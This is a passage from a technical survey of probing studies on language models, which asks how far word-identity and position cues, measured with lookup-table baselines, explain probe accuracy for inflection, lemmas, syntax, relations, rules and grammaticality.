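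The comparisons above measure how much all the words contribute together. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, looked for the individual tokens that matter most. They averaged BERT's token vectors at each layer, leaving out the marker at the start of the sentence, and trained probes on five of the tasks from Conneau and colleagues. They then gave each token a saliency score, which estimates how much its vector contributes to the correct answer:

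s_i = (∂y_c / ∂h_avg) · h_i

Here y_c is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, h_avg is the average vector and h_i is the vector of token i. The derivative is the rate at which the probability changes with each dimension of the average. The dot product multiplies each rate by the token's value in that dimension and adds the results.

Suppose vectors have two dimensions, and the probability rises by 0.2 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. A token with the vector (3, 1) scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A token with the vector (0.5, 1) scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because the two effects cancel.

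The rates hold only for small changes around the average vector, and a token with a large vector tends to get a large score. The published rankings also ignore the sign of the score and include only tokens that occur more than 128 times, so they exclude rare words, however informative.

For object number, the articles "a" and "an" and the ending "##s" are among the highest-scoring tokens. For tense, the endings "##ed" and "##s" rank highly in all layers. BERT's tokenizer splits words missing from its vocabulary and marks each piece that continues a word with "##", so "##s" occurs in the plurals and verb forms of less common words.

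The training and test sets share no target verbs, but different verbs can end in the same token, "##ed", so a probe can apply what it learned about this token to a verb it has never seen. A token-ID baseline would pick up the same cue, but a whole-word table would miss it. Similarly, the article "a" before the object shows that the object is singular, whatever the noun is.

Probe accuracy is also weak evidence that BERT's layers find the main verb. On tense, the probe scores 0.87 in layer 1 and 0.89 from layer 4 onward, and averaged fastText vectors also score 0.89. On object number, the probe rises from 0.82 to 0.86 in the middle layers, about six points above averaged fastText vectors.

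Mohebbi and colleagues left subject number out of their analysis because they found many wrong labels. For example, the subjects of "Zeus is the child of Cronus and Rhea" and "Jess had never done anything this wild" are labelled plural, apparently because the names end in "s". A probe or baseline that treats a final "s" as a sign of the plural is scored as correct on these sentences, so the errors reward the kind of shortcut that the task should exclude.

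### Why an influential token need not be a shortcut

The ending "##s" can mark a plural noun, as in "books", or a present-tense verb, as in "reads". A lookup table cannot distinguish these uses. To see whether BERT does, Mohebbi and colleagues plotted the vectors of "##s" in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. After the first few layers, the plural and verb uses form separate clusters. The verbs "does" and "works" fall near the verb cluster, and the irregular plurals "men" and "children" fall near the plural one, although none of these words contains the token "##s".

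A high saliency score for "##s" in a later layer is therefore compatible with a probe that uses context, because the score belongs to the token's contextual vector and not to its identity. The t-SNE plots don't show how accurately the noun and verb uses can be separated, since t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between clusters. A probe trained only on "##s" vectors to tell nouns from verbs would measure this directly, because the token's identity couldn't help it.

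A clearer example is the task with swapped clauses, where "The glass broke and I cut myself" becomes "I cut myself and the glass broke", with the same words. The tokens "and" and "but" have some of the highest saliency scores, which grow through the layers. But "and" appears in both versions, so its identity barely helps predict the label, and naive Bayes on single words scores 50.5%.

The researchers compared each token's vector before and after the swap. The vectors of "and" and "but" changed substantially, while those of other words hardly changed. The change was larger in layers where the probe was more accurate, with accuracy rising from 0.55 in layer 1 to 0.76 in layer 9. BERT's vector for the conjunction evidently depends on the order of the clauses, so this influential token carries information from its context.

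Saliency shows where a probe finds its information, and the baseline measures how much of that information the token's identity could supply. A direct check is to give the model the influential word by itself. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) did this for tasks where the probe predicts a property of a target word from the vector of that word or another one. When the words were encoded without a sentence, the target words' vectors gave high accuracy, but the other words' vectors did no better than chance. Any above-chance accuracy from those other words in full sentences must therefore come from context.

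Mohebbi and colleagues instead retrained the probes on 10% of the data and compared the new saliency scores with the original ones. The average correlation was 0.84 for tense and 0.60 for object number, and they conclude that the results come from the representations and not the probe. But 10% is still 10,000 sentences, which is plenty for learning that "##ed" indicates the past, so a probe that relied on a shortcut would probably pass this test too.

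### Length and the position of the last token

Counting the words gives a sentence's exact length, so the obvious baseline for a length probe is perfect. The probe can therefore show only whether positional information is still readable from the vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the number of words and rounded its answers, which were exactly right for 91% of sentences at layer 1, 70% at layer 7 and 44% at layer 12.

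The score is high in layer 1 because BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. The average over a sentence of n tokens therefore includes the average of the first n position vectors, which changes with n. Later layers mix this information with the other information they compute.

Some tokens retain position information through more layers than others. In the higher layers, the full stop and the separator that BERT adds at the end of the input contribute most to the length estimate. Plots of their vectors still show a clear ordering by position in the last layers, while plots for "the" and "and" do not. The final token's position almost determines the sentence's length, so a probe that can recover that position needs little other information to estimate length.

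This matters for newer work, because researchers often use the last token's vector to represent a whole sentence. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does this when it compares the layers of language models on several of the tasks from Conneau and colleagues, with length grouped into short, medium and long. If the final tokens' vectors in these models also encode their positions, the length task measures how well a layer preserves the last token's position, not whether it summarises the sentence.

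Dalvi and colleagues found position neurons with the method they had used to rank neurons for parts of speech. They trained a probe to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The top neuron's activation is strongly negative at the beginning, moves towards zero in the middle and becomes strongly positive at the end. Their label-free ranking, which compares separately trained models, placed the same position neurons near the top.

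The labels in this task are positions, so a lookup table indexed by a word's position and the sentence's length would predict them perfectly. The result therefore shows only that the network tracks position. The agreement between the two rankings is more informative, because it suggests that separately trained translation models all learn to track position. A part-of-speech probe can also gain some accuracy from position neurons, since position alone beats the global majority baseline on that task.

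### Linking each word to its neighbour

Position is an especially strong cue to the shape of a sentence's tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe that Maudslay and Cotterell later tested on invented words. The probe predicts distances between words, and Hewitt and Manning recover a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

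The position-only baseline links each word to the next one, whatever the words are. In "The dog chased the cat", it correctly links "the–dog", "dog–chased" and "the–cat", but it also links "chased" to the second "the" instead of to "cat", so three of its four links are right.

A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth is taken as the root, which is usually the main verb. The table compares the baselines with the trained models on *Wall Street Journal* text, in percent.

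| Method or vectors | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's static embeddings | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Average of static embeddings, weighted by distance | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on the static embeddings | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Position alone predicts the links in a syntax tree much better than word identity alone, but word identity is better for predicting the root. This is because the first word of a sentence is seldom its main verb, while a word's identity often shows whether it is a verb. The right single-cue baseline can therefore differ between two properties of the same tree.

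The neighbour baseline finds every link between adjacent words and no others, so adjacent words account for about 49% of the links. Even if BERT's probe found all of these, it would have to find at least 66% of the links between non-adjacent words (33.6 of the remaining 51.1 points) to reach 82.5%. The untrained LSTM could reach its score with only 21% of them, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees mostly differ from the chain of neighbours in simple ways. Their probe does considerably better on trained vectors than position or untrained mixing of the words can explain.

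An overall score hides large differences between grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and measured the share of correct links separately for 42 relations. For BERT, three properties of a relation account for 74% of the variation in this share: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the heads (the upper word in each pair). The other models show a similar pattern.

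The researchers measured distance on a logarithmic scale. Other things being equal, doubling the typical distance is associated with a score about 17 points lower. Their diversity measure counts similar words as less diverse than dissimilar ones, and each additional bit of diversity is associated with a score about 8 points lower.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. But the probe may be partly responsible, since a relation with a few similar heads is also easier to recognise from the words alone. Scoring a baseline that uses only distance and word identity separately on each relation would show how much of the pattern these cues can produce without a language model.

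## Word identity and inflection in 25 language models

Most of the probing results so far come from BERT, ELMo and other models released before 2021. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared such models with newer ones by training probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, in six languages. One set of probes predicts a word's lemma, or dictionary form. The other predicts its inflection, such as "past" or "plural". For "walked", the correct answers are "walk" and "past".

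### Data, split words and probes

The sentences come from Universal Dependencies treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 11,720 distinct forms and 7,848 lemmas. There are eight inflection labels, and the most common, "singular", covers 36% of the words. Li and Subramani used 70% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They balanced the split by inflection label but allowed the same word to appear in both sets, so a probe can increase its test accuracy by memorizing words.

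When a tokenizer splits a word, the probe receives only the vector of the last piece. In a left-to-right model, this is the only piece whose vector can depend on the whole word. At the input, however, each vector depends only on its own piece. If "walked" is split into "walk" and "ed", the probe at the input receives only the vector for "ed", which reveals the inflection but not the lemma.

The four Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, and the linear probe identifies 31.5% of Russian lemmas at the input of all four. A quarter of the way through the layers, it identifies between 89% and 96%. Most of this increase probably comes from the models combining the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 split 36% to 42% of English words, compared with 17% for Gemma 2, 7% for BERT and 2% for DeBERTa.

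The linear probe is a ridge regression, whose weights come from a single formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is the vector of one training word. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 everywhere else. The constant λ, set to 0.01, discourages large weights. The probe multiplies a new word's vector by W and picks the label with the highest score. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 64 units. Li and Subramani also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, but only for inflection because there were too many lemmas. The random forests were less accurate than the other two probes.

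### Accuracy and selectivity

The table gives the linear probe's English results for one model from each family. Each cell shows accuracy in percent, then selectivity, which is that accuracy minus accuracy on random labels, in percentage points. Depth runs from 0% at the input to 100% at the last layer.

| Model | Inflection, 0% | Inflection, 50% | Inflection, 100% | Lemma, 0% | Lemma, 50% | Lemma, 100% |
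|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 93.4 / 34.8 | 97.7 / 55.6 | 95.1 / 60.9 | 85.8 / 9.4 | 66.5 / 13.4 | 50.7 / 10.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 93.9 / 27.9 | 97.2 / 54.5 | 95.5 / 68.1 | 91.4 / 6.2 | 67.3 / 15.8 | 30.9 / 5.4 |
| GPT-2-XL | 92.9 / 28.9 | 97.3 / 54.9 | 91.5 / 55.3 | 90.6 / 9.2 | 73.7 / 17.2 | 60.9 / 13.5 |
| Goldfish English | 93.4 / 34.1 | 97.2 / 52.2 | 94.9 / 55.6 | 92.6 / 1.7 | 75.5 / 9.6 | 65.2 / 11.0 |
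| mT5-Base | 92.0 / 22.9 | 96.9 / 46.2 | 95.8 / 53.0 | 86.8 / 0.3 | 73.1 / 4.7 | 61.9 / 6.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 94.2 / 1.7 | 97.4 / 41.6 | 95.3 / 48.4 | 98.0 / −0.2 | 86.5 / 13.4 | 77.2 / 14.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 89.7 / 12.8 | 95.9 / 53.8 | 96.5 / 52.8 | 83.2 / 1.1 | 75.5 / 15.2 | 76.3 / 14.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93.6 / 13.1 | 96.3 / 56.5 | 94.8 / 51.2 | 94.4 / 3.6 | 69.4 / 13.6 | 72.8 / 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5 / 5.9 | 96.6 / 53.8 | 95.8 / 52.3 | 91.6 / −0.6 | 76.9 / 12.1 | 78.1 / 9.9 |
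| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.2 / 4.1 | 97.4 / 48.2 | 96.2 / 49.7 | 86.4 / −0.3 | 79.6 / 14.6 | 74.9 / 11.7 |

Inflection accuracy stays near or above 90% throughout, while lemma accuracy falls. The pattern is similar in old and new models. At mid-depth, random labels lower the inflection probe's accuracy by 42 to 57 points but the lemma probe's by only 5 to 17.

Li and Subramani conclude that the models encode inflection in a general way and that the lemma probes mostly memorise. Thousands of plural nouns can share a direction in the model's vectors, and a probe that finds it can label all of them. Random labels have no such direction, so the inflection probe's accuracy falls sharply. The lemma probe loses little accuracy on random labels, which suggests that it was already learning each word separately.

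The nonlinear probe is about as accurate as the linear one on inflection, so inflection seems to be linearly readable. The researchers also conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers. The nonlinear probe does identify more lemmas than the linear one in 18 of the 20 models tested on English at 50% and 75% depth, but in only seven at the last layer. The lower count at the last layer may reflect a limit of the probe, which must compress each vector to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lemmas.

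### Lemmas with only one form

The low selectivity for lemmas may come largely from the data. If a lemma occurs in only one form, the probe must memorise the label for that form, as it would with a random label. It can generalise only when a lemma has several forms, such as "walk", "walks" and "walked". Selectivity should therefore rise with the number of forms per lemma. The next table compares the two for Qwen2.5-7B at mid-depth, using Li and Subramani's word counts.

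| Language | Forms per lemma | Lemma accuracy, linear | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 84.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| German | 1.32 | 81.1 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| English | 1.49 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| French | 1.77 | 80.1 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 83.4 | 21.8 | 17.5 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 12.8 |

The linear probe follows this order except in Turkish, which has the smallest dataset, with fewer than 15,000 training words. A linear probe may fit random labels there as easily as real ones. In Chinese, the real task and the control task are practically the same, so selectivity would be near zero even if the model grouped related forms perfectly. The Russian result suggests that Qwen2.5 does group related forms to some extent.

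Selectivity for inflection has a different problem. At Pythia's input, the probe correctly predicts 94.2% of the real labels and 92.5% of the random ones, so it can memorise nearly all of them. At mid-depth, its accuracy is 3.2 points higher on the real labels and 36.7 points lower on the random ones. Over 90% of the rise in selectivity therefore comes from the probe getting worse at recognising individual words.

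Li and Subramani also probed Pythia and OLMo 2 at different stages of training. Inflection accuracy is high throughout, even at Pythia's first checkpoint, which is from step 1, when the weights are still almost random. Lemma accuracy falls during training, and selectivity rises. This matches Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained networks preserve their input words better than trained ones. High inflection accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about inflection.

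In another experiment, Li and Subramani added a vector for a chosen inflection to the model's activations and checked whether the probe's answer changed. It did in 98% to 100% of cases at most layers. But a linear probe's answer will almost always change if the added vector is large enough, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the model's own output.

### What a lookup table would probably score

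Li and Subramani do not report a single-token baseline, and they note that they did not separately examine forms with several grammatical functions, such as English infinitives and present-tense verbs. The estimates here are therefore inferences from their other results.

For lemmas, a lookup table would fail only on forms missing from the training data and on a few ambiguous ones, such as "saw" (from "see", or the tool) and "left" (from "leave", or the direction). A probe cannot predict a lemma absent from its training data, so the 98% accuracy at Pythia's input means nearly all the test lemmas occur there. The table would probably score above 90%, higher than any English linear probe scores at mid-depth or in the last layer. Lemma accuracy in those layers mainly measures how much of the word's identity the probe can still recover.

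For inflection, the table would label nearly every "walked" and "happiest" correctly, but it would mislabel the less common uses of ambiguous forms. "Read" can be a base form or a past form, "cut" can be a verb or a singular noun, and "works" can be a plural noun or a third-person verb.

The lookup table would probably score about as well as the probe at the input, as it did in Zhang and Bowman's experiments. The input probe labels 90% to 94% of the English words correctly. If we use its accuracy as the baseline, the mid-depth probes in the first table close 42% to 70% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

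Some of that gain comes from reassembling split words, but probably not all of it, and context is the most likely source of the rest. DeBERTa's tokenizer splits only 2.2% of words, yet its probe gains 4.3 points between the input and 25% depth. The nonlinear probe is usually less than a point better at the input, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain the lower scores there.

Accuracy on individual ambiguous forms would settle the question, but the closest published figures are for each inflection, averaged over layers. The linear probes on the three GPT-2 models label 97% to 98% of plural nouns correctly but only 81% to 83% of third-person verbs. Both kinds of word usually end in "s", and plural nouns are five times as common in the data, so the probes may be labeling ambiguous forms "plural" by default.

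### Reading the exact token at each depth

Lemma probes track a word's identity only indirectly. The token-identity probes in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, a study from June 2026, measure it directly. For a token with vector h at some layer, the probe computes

z = Wh + b

and compares the direction of z with the direction of every static embedding in the model's vocabulary. The closest embedding is the probe's answer. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and a weak penalty keeps it from moving far. Before training, the probe therefore just picks the static embedding closest in direction to the layer's own vector.

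This probe uses the same matrix for all tokens, so it can identify tokens that weren't in its training text and has less capacity to memorise individual ones. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary and can identify only tokens that appeared in training. The researchers typically trained the probe on 3,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts.

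Token accuracy drops after the earliest layers, is lowest around the middle of the network, and then partly recovers. Li and Subramani describe lemma accuracy as declining steadily, but their figures show a similar dip and recovery in several newer models. The table gives the linear probe's lemma accuracy in English.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
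| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

This dip lowers a probe's accuracy in the middle layers on properties that depend mostly on the word. It also lowers accuracy on random labels, which raises selectivity. Ranking layers by accuracy may therefore favour the early ones, while ranking them by selectivity may favour the middle ones. Conditional probing reduces both biases.

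### Why words matter even when they are harder to read

The lexicality study also tested how strongly shared words affect the similarity of sentences. In one example, the first sentence is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor is the first sentence with "inside" changed to "outside". A layer passes if the first sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures were most common around the middle of the network, where the exact token is also hardest to recover.

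These results are compatible because losing a word's exact identity can strengthen the effect of shared wording. The token probe must distinguish a word from everything else in the vocabulary, whereas the distance between two sentences depends on all their words. If a middle layer gives "inside" and "outside" nearly the same vector, the probe will confuse them and its accuracy will fall. But the first sentence and the distractor, which differ only in that word, will become more alike.

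Weak representations of meaning could also cause these failures. Scores on several tests of sentence meaning dip at about the same depth, so the paraphrase may be too far from the original. According to the study, its probes do not establish a cause.

Its experiment on model editing is more direct evidence that wording affects a model's behaviour. The researchers edited a model's weights to change single facts and gave it prompts about other facts. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of prompts worded differently.

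### Sparse autoencoder features for single words

Another way to look for word identity is to break a model's vectors into parts without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a language model's vectors from a large set of learned directions, with only a few active at a time, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) explains. It approximates a vector x as

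x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and each f is its activation. Nearly all the activations are zero for any given token. Each direction with its activation is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

Some features respond almost exclusively to one word. The forum post *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases* attributes this to the training data, in which single words and word pairs recur far more often than any specific longer context. The post proposes adding a lookup table indexed by the current token, so that the features do not have to store information about individual tokens. With the table, autoencoders for GPT-2 Small generally reached the same quality about eight times faster. The table works much like a single-token baseline, leaving the features to explain the remainder.

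Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million features from six models. For GPT-2 Small, they looked at the 20 tokens that most activate each feature. They counted a feature as single-token if its highest activation exceeded the second highest by at least 30% of the highest value and at least 60% of the 20 tokens were variants of one complete word. Variants include inflected forms, so the feature for "follow", which also responds to "follows", "followed" and "following", is closer to a lemma detector than to a token detector.

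Only 364 of GPT-2 Small's 294,912 features met these criteria, and 331 of them were in layer 0, before the model mixes information between words. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used a different rule, which selects features whose direction matches one static embedding much better than any other, but only from the top 1% of each layer on this measure. It selected between 82 and 157 features in each of the first 12 layers. This spread is more even than GPT-2 Small's partly because the rule can select at most about 164 of the 16,384 features in each layer. The Gemma result still shows that some directions in later layers resemble the static embeddings of particular words.

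Cho and colleagues then took the single-token features selected by the second rule and removed them one at a time. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution f·d from the model's vector and let the model finish its computation. They measured the change in the word's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability for the next token. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activations.

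Removing single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one autoencoder. The effect was usually small. For Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope autoencoders, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.26 lowers the odds of the word by about 23%. Across models, features for numbers had the largest average effect (0.52), while only 13% of those for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1.

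These features are mostly active where the word itself occurs, so the test measures the model's tendency to predict the same word again next, not whether the model can still recognise the current word.

Removing features from early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing them from late layers. Much of this difference could arise even if the disruption per layer were equal, because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, layers in the first quarter have roughly seven times as many layers after them as those in the last quarter.

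The word often remained readable after Cho and colleagues removed its feature. They checked this by applying the model's output weights directly to the altered vector and ranking the vocabulary. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, the word stayed within about twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the autoencoders were trained, but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the language models may also be responsible. Either way, deleting a word's most obvious feature does not reliably delete the word's identity, so a probe on the altered vector could still use that identity.

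## Word cues in recent probes for relations, rules and grammaticality

Unlike inflection, the relation between two people in a text and the grammaticality of a sentence have no obvious word from which a lookup table could predict them. Researchers who trained probes for such properties in 2025 and 2026 mostly looked for word cues by tracing a probe's answer back to individual tokens, testing the probe on words absent from its training data, or comparing sentences that differ by a single word, rather than by using a lookup table.

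### Relations between entities

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026) trained linear probes to name the relation that a text expresses between two entities, such as "child" or "crosses". Each model was given a text with both names blanked out and asked to write it in full. The probes used the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, just before the model wrote the second name. The four models were Llama 3 versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B.

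With five possible relations and five training examples of each, the best accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. With all 16 relations in the dataset, the average F1 score was between 66.8% and 72.1%. For the largest Llama model, the F1 score for individual relations ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation".

Words could explain much of this. In one text, a woman is the "mother of" the missing person and the correct relation is "child", so a table that maps "mother" to "child" might be enough. The researchers also found that probes were more precise on relations whose example texts share more vocabulary.

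To see which tokens a probe depends on, they used the fact that an attention head's output is a sum with one term for each earlier token. A linear probe's score therefore splits into one part per token:

s_j = Σ_m w_m · x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of input m that comes from token j, and w_m is the probe's weight for the relation it predicted minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. The researchers then gave each token a lexical score, which is high if the token is typical of the predicted relation's training examples and rare in those of the other relations.

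The two scores were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation between 0.095 and 0.115 across the four models. Tokens typical of the predicted relation supplied 48% to 49% of the positive evidence. The researchers counted an error as closely following the lexical scores if the correlation was at least 0.30 and typical tokens supplied at least half of the positive evidence. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probes' errors met both conditions. They conclude that word cues may contribute to the probes' decisions but are not the main basis for them.

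The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it gives every token in the text equal weight. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, the same token is at the top of both rankings, and the other 49 are in unrelated orders. The expected correlation is 0.06, even if the probe's answer depends entirely on the top token. If the rankings share their top two tokens, the expected correlation is about 0.12. A lexical score based on five examples per relation is also noisy, which lowers the correlation further.

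The 48% is hard to judge without knowing what share of all tokens have a positive lexical score. If only a fifth do, the evidence is heavily concentrated on typical words. Counting only errors also misses cases where a word cue leads to the right answer, which are probably more common. As with the saliency scores for BERT, a later token can receive credit for information that came from "crosses". A word-based classifier trained on the same five examples per relation would be a more direct test.

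### Rules tested on a second vocabulary

The rule study, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (March 2026), removes word identity as a cue by design. Its sequences follow one of six patterns: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA or ABBB. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third, and the probe classifies the pattern.

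The researchers used two vocabularies with no words in common, with 20 sequences per pattern in each. They trained the probe on one vocabulary, tested it on the other, then swapped the two and averaged the results. A lookup table would have no entry for any test word, so it could do no better than chance.

The researchers also trained a second probe to identify the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B, the rule probe was most accurate in the middle layers, and the last-word probe became less accurate at about the same depth. Three other base models from the Qwen3 and Llama families and the chat model Gemma3-12B-IT showed the same general pattern. The researchers conclude that middle layers turn information about particular tokens into rules that apply to any vocabulary.

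The baseline should be 50%, not the 17% expected from guessing among six patterns. The three visible words of the last example narrow the choice to two patterns. If they follow ABB, for instance, the pattern is either ABBA or ABBB. A probe that detected only which of those three words are repeated would be right half the time, so only accuracy above 50% shows that the vectors contain anything from the two complete examples.

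The decline in word identity also needs care. Both probes receive the change that a layer makes to a token's vector:

Δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l

A middle layer may add little information about the last word because the vector already contains it. The result describes what each layer adds, and doesn't show that the word has become unreadable in the full vector. The lexicality study did find a dip in how well the word could be read from full vectors, though in other models.

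A second test compared the overall arrangement of the vectors for the two vocabularies, which was also most similar in the middle layers. The researchers mixed patterns of three and four words in that test, so length could explain part of the similarity. Length can't explain the probe's accuracy, because all the patterns for the probe have four words.

### What minimal pairs remove

Grammaticality probes rely heavily on minimal pairs, in which a small difference makes one of two sentences ungrammatical, as in "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, all generated from templates.

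Pairing removes every cue that both sentences share. "Cats" and "licked" each occur once in a grammatical sentence and once in an ungrammatical one, so a table that predicts grammaticality from either word is right half the time. Topic and style don't help, and the two sentences are usually the same length or nearly the same.

The word that differs can still be a cue. If every subject in a set were plural, "themselves" would always be correct and "itself" always wrong, and a lookup table keyed on the last word would score 100%. Varying the subject too fixes this, as in these four sentences from SyntaxGym, another collection of grammatical tests.

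| Sentence | Grammatical | Verb agrees with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the clerks knows many people. | yes | no |
| The farmer near the clerks know many people. | no | yes |
| The farmers near the clerk knows many people. | no | yes |
| The farmers near the clerk know many people. | yes | no |

Every word now occurs equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so no single word predicts the label. The verb and the noun next to it still predict it together, because the verb is correct exactly when it disagrees with that noun. The Pythia-410M probe could have learned this same reverse rule, which would score 100% here. Balancing single words therefore isn't enough, and the probe also has to succeed on a different kind of sentence from those it was trained on.

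### Grammaticality probes on other test sets

Both grammaticality studies of 2026 use transfer of this kind. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, from May, created training data from 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. A linear probe learned to separate the originals from the damaged versions using the vector of the last token, which is normally a punctuation mark.

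These training data contain some word cues. The inserted words come from a list in which every word is equally likely, so damaged sentences contain more rare words. The last token can also reveal the label, because an insertion or a shuffle sometimes leaves a word at the end instead of a full stop. This would happen in about 6% of damaged 20-token sentences, so a table keyed on the last token would score around 53%.

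Neither cue should help much on test sentences that people wrote or designed to isolate a grammatical rule. The researchers tested the probe on BLiMP, on SyntaxGym and on CoLA, a collection of single sentences with grammaticality labels. They compared it with the model's length-adjusted probability for each sentence. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, with the probe first and the probability second. The BLiMP figures are the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. The other figures are AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

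| Model | BLiMP, pairs | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 / 0.67–0.69 | 0.66–0.70 / 0.50–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84–0.85 / 0.78 | 0.81–0.82 / 0.68–0.70 | 0.61–0.66 / 0.51–0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86–0.87 / 0.75 | 0.79–0.81 / 0.62–0.65 | 0.59–0.64 / 0.49–0.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.80–0.81 / 0.79–0.80 | 0.74–0.76 / 0.68–0.70 | 0.55–0.60 / 0.52–0.56 |

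The probe's success on BLiMP and CoLA is good evidence that it learned more than the word cues in its training data. Its scores are lowest on SyntaxGym, where sets like the farmer sentences cancel single-word cues and include misleading nearby words. This could mean that single-word cues help on the other sets, but the SyntaxGym sentences may also be harder for other reasons.

Results for individual rules suggest that combinations of nearby words matter. On pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scores 0.98 for agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these cats", where the two words are usually close together. It scores 0.74 on islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. To detect island violations, a model has to use more of the sentence's structure.

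The same English-trained probe also worked, though less well, in six other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, its AUC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in Italian and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66, 0.56 and 0.47 for sentence probability. Memorising English words would help little in these languages, as with the two vocabularies in the rule study. Sentence probability did better than the probe on Dutch minimal pairs (0.86 compared with 0.84).

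Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones:

θ = μ_grammatical − μ_ungrammatical

It then labels a sentence grammatical if the dot product of θ with the sentence's vector is positive.

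Li and Kim first subtracted from each vector the average of all vectors for the same token, to remove the token's identity. Suppose that in some direction "likes" scores 5 in grammatical sentences and 3 in ungrammatical ones, while "like" scores 1 and −1. No single cut-off separates the two kinds of sentence. Subtracting each word's average, which is 4 for "likes" and 0 for "like", gives both words a score of 1 in grammatical sentences and −1 in ungrammatical ones, so a cut-off at zero separates them.

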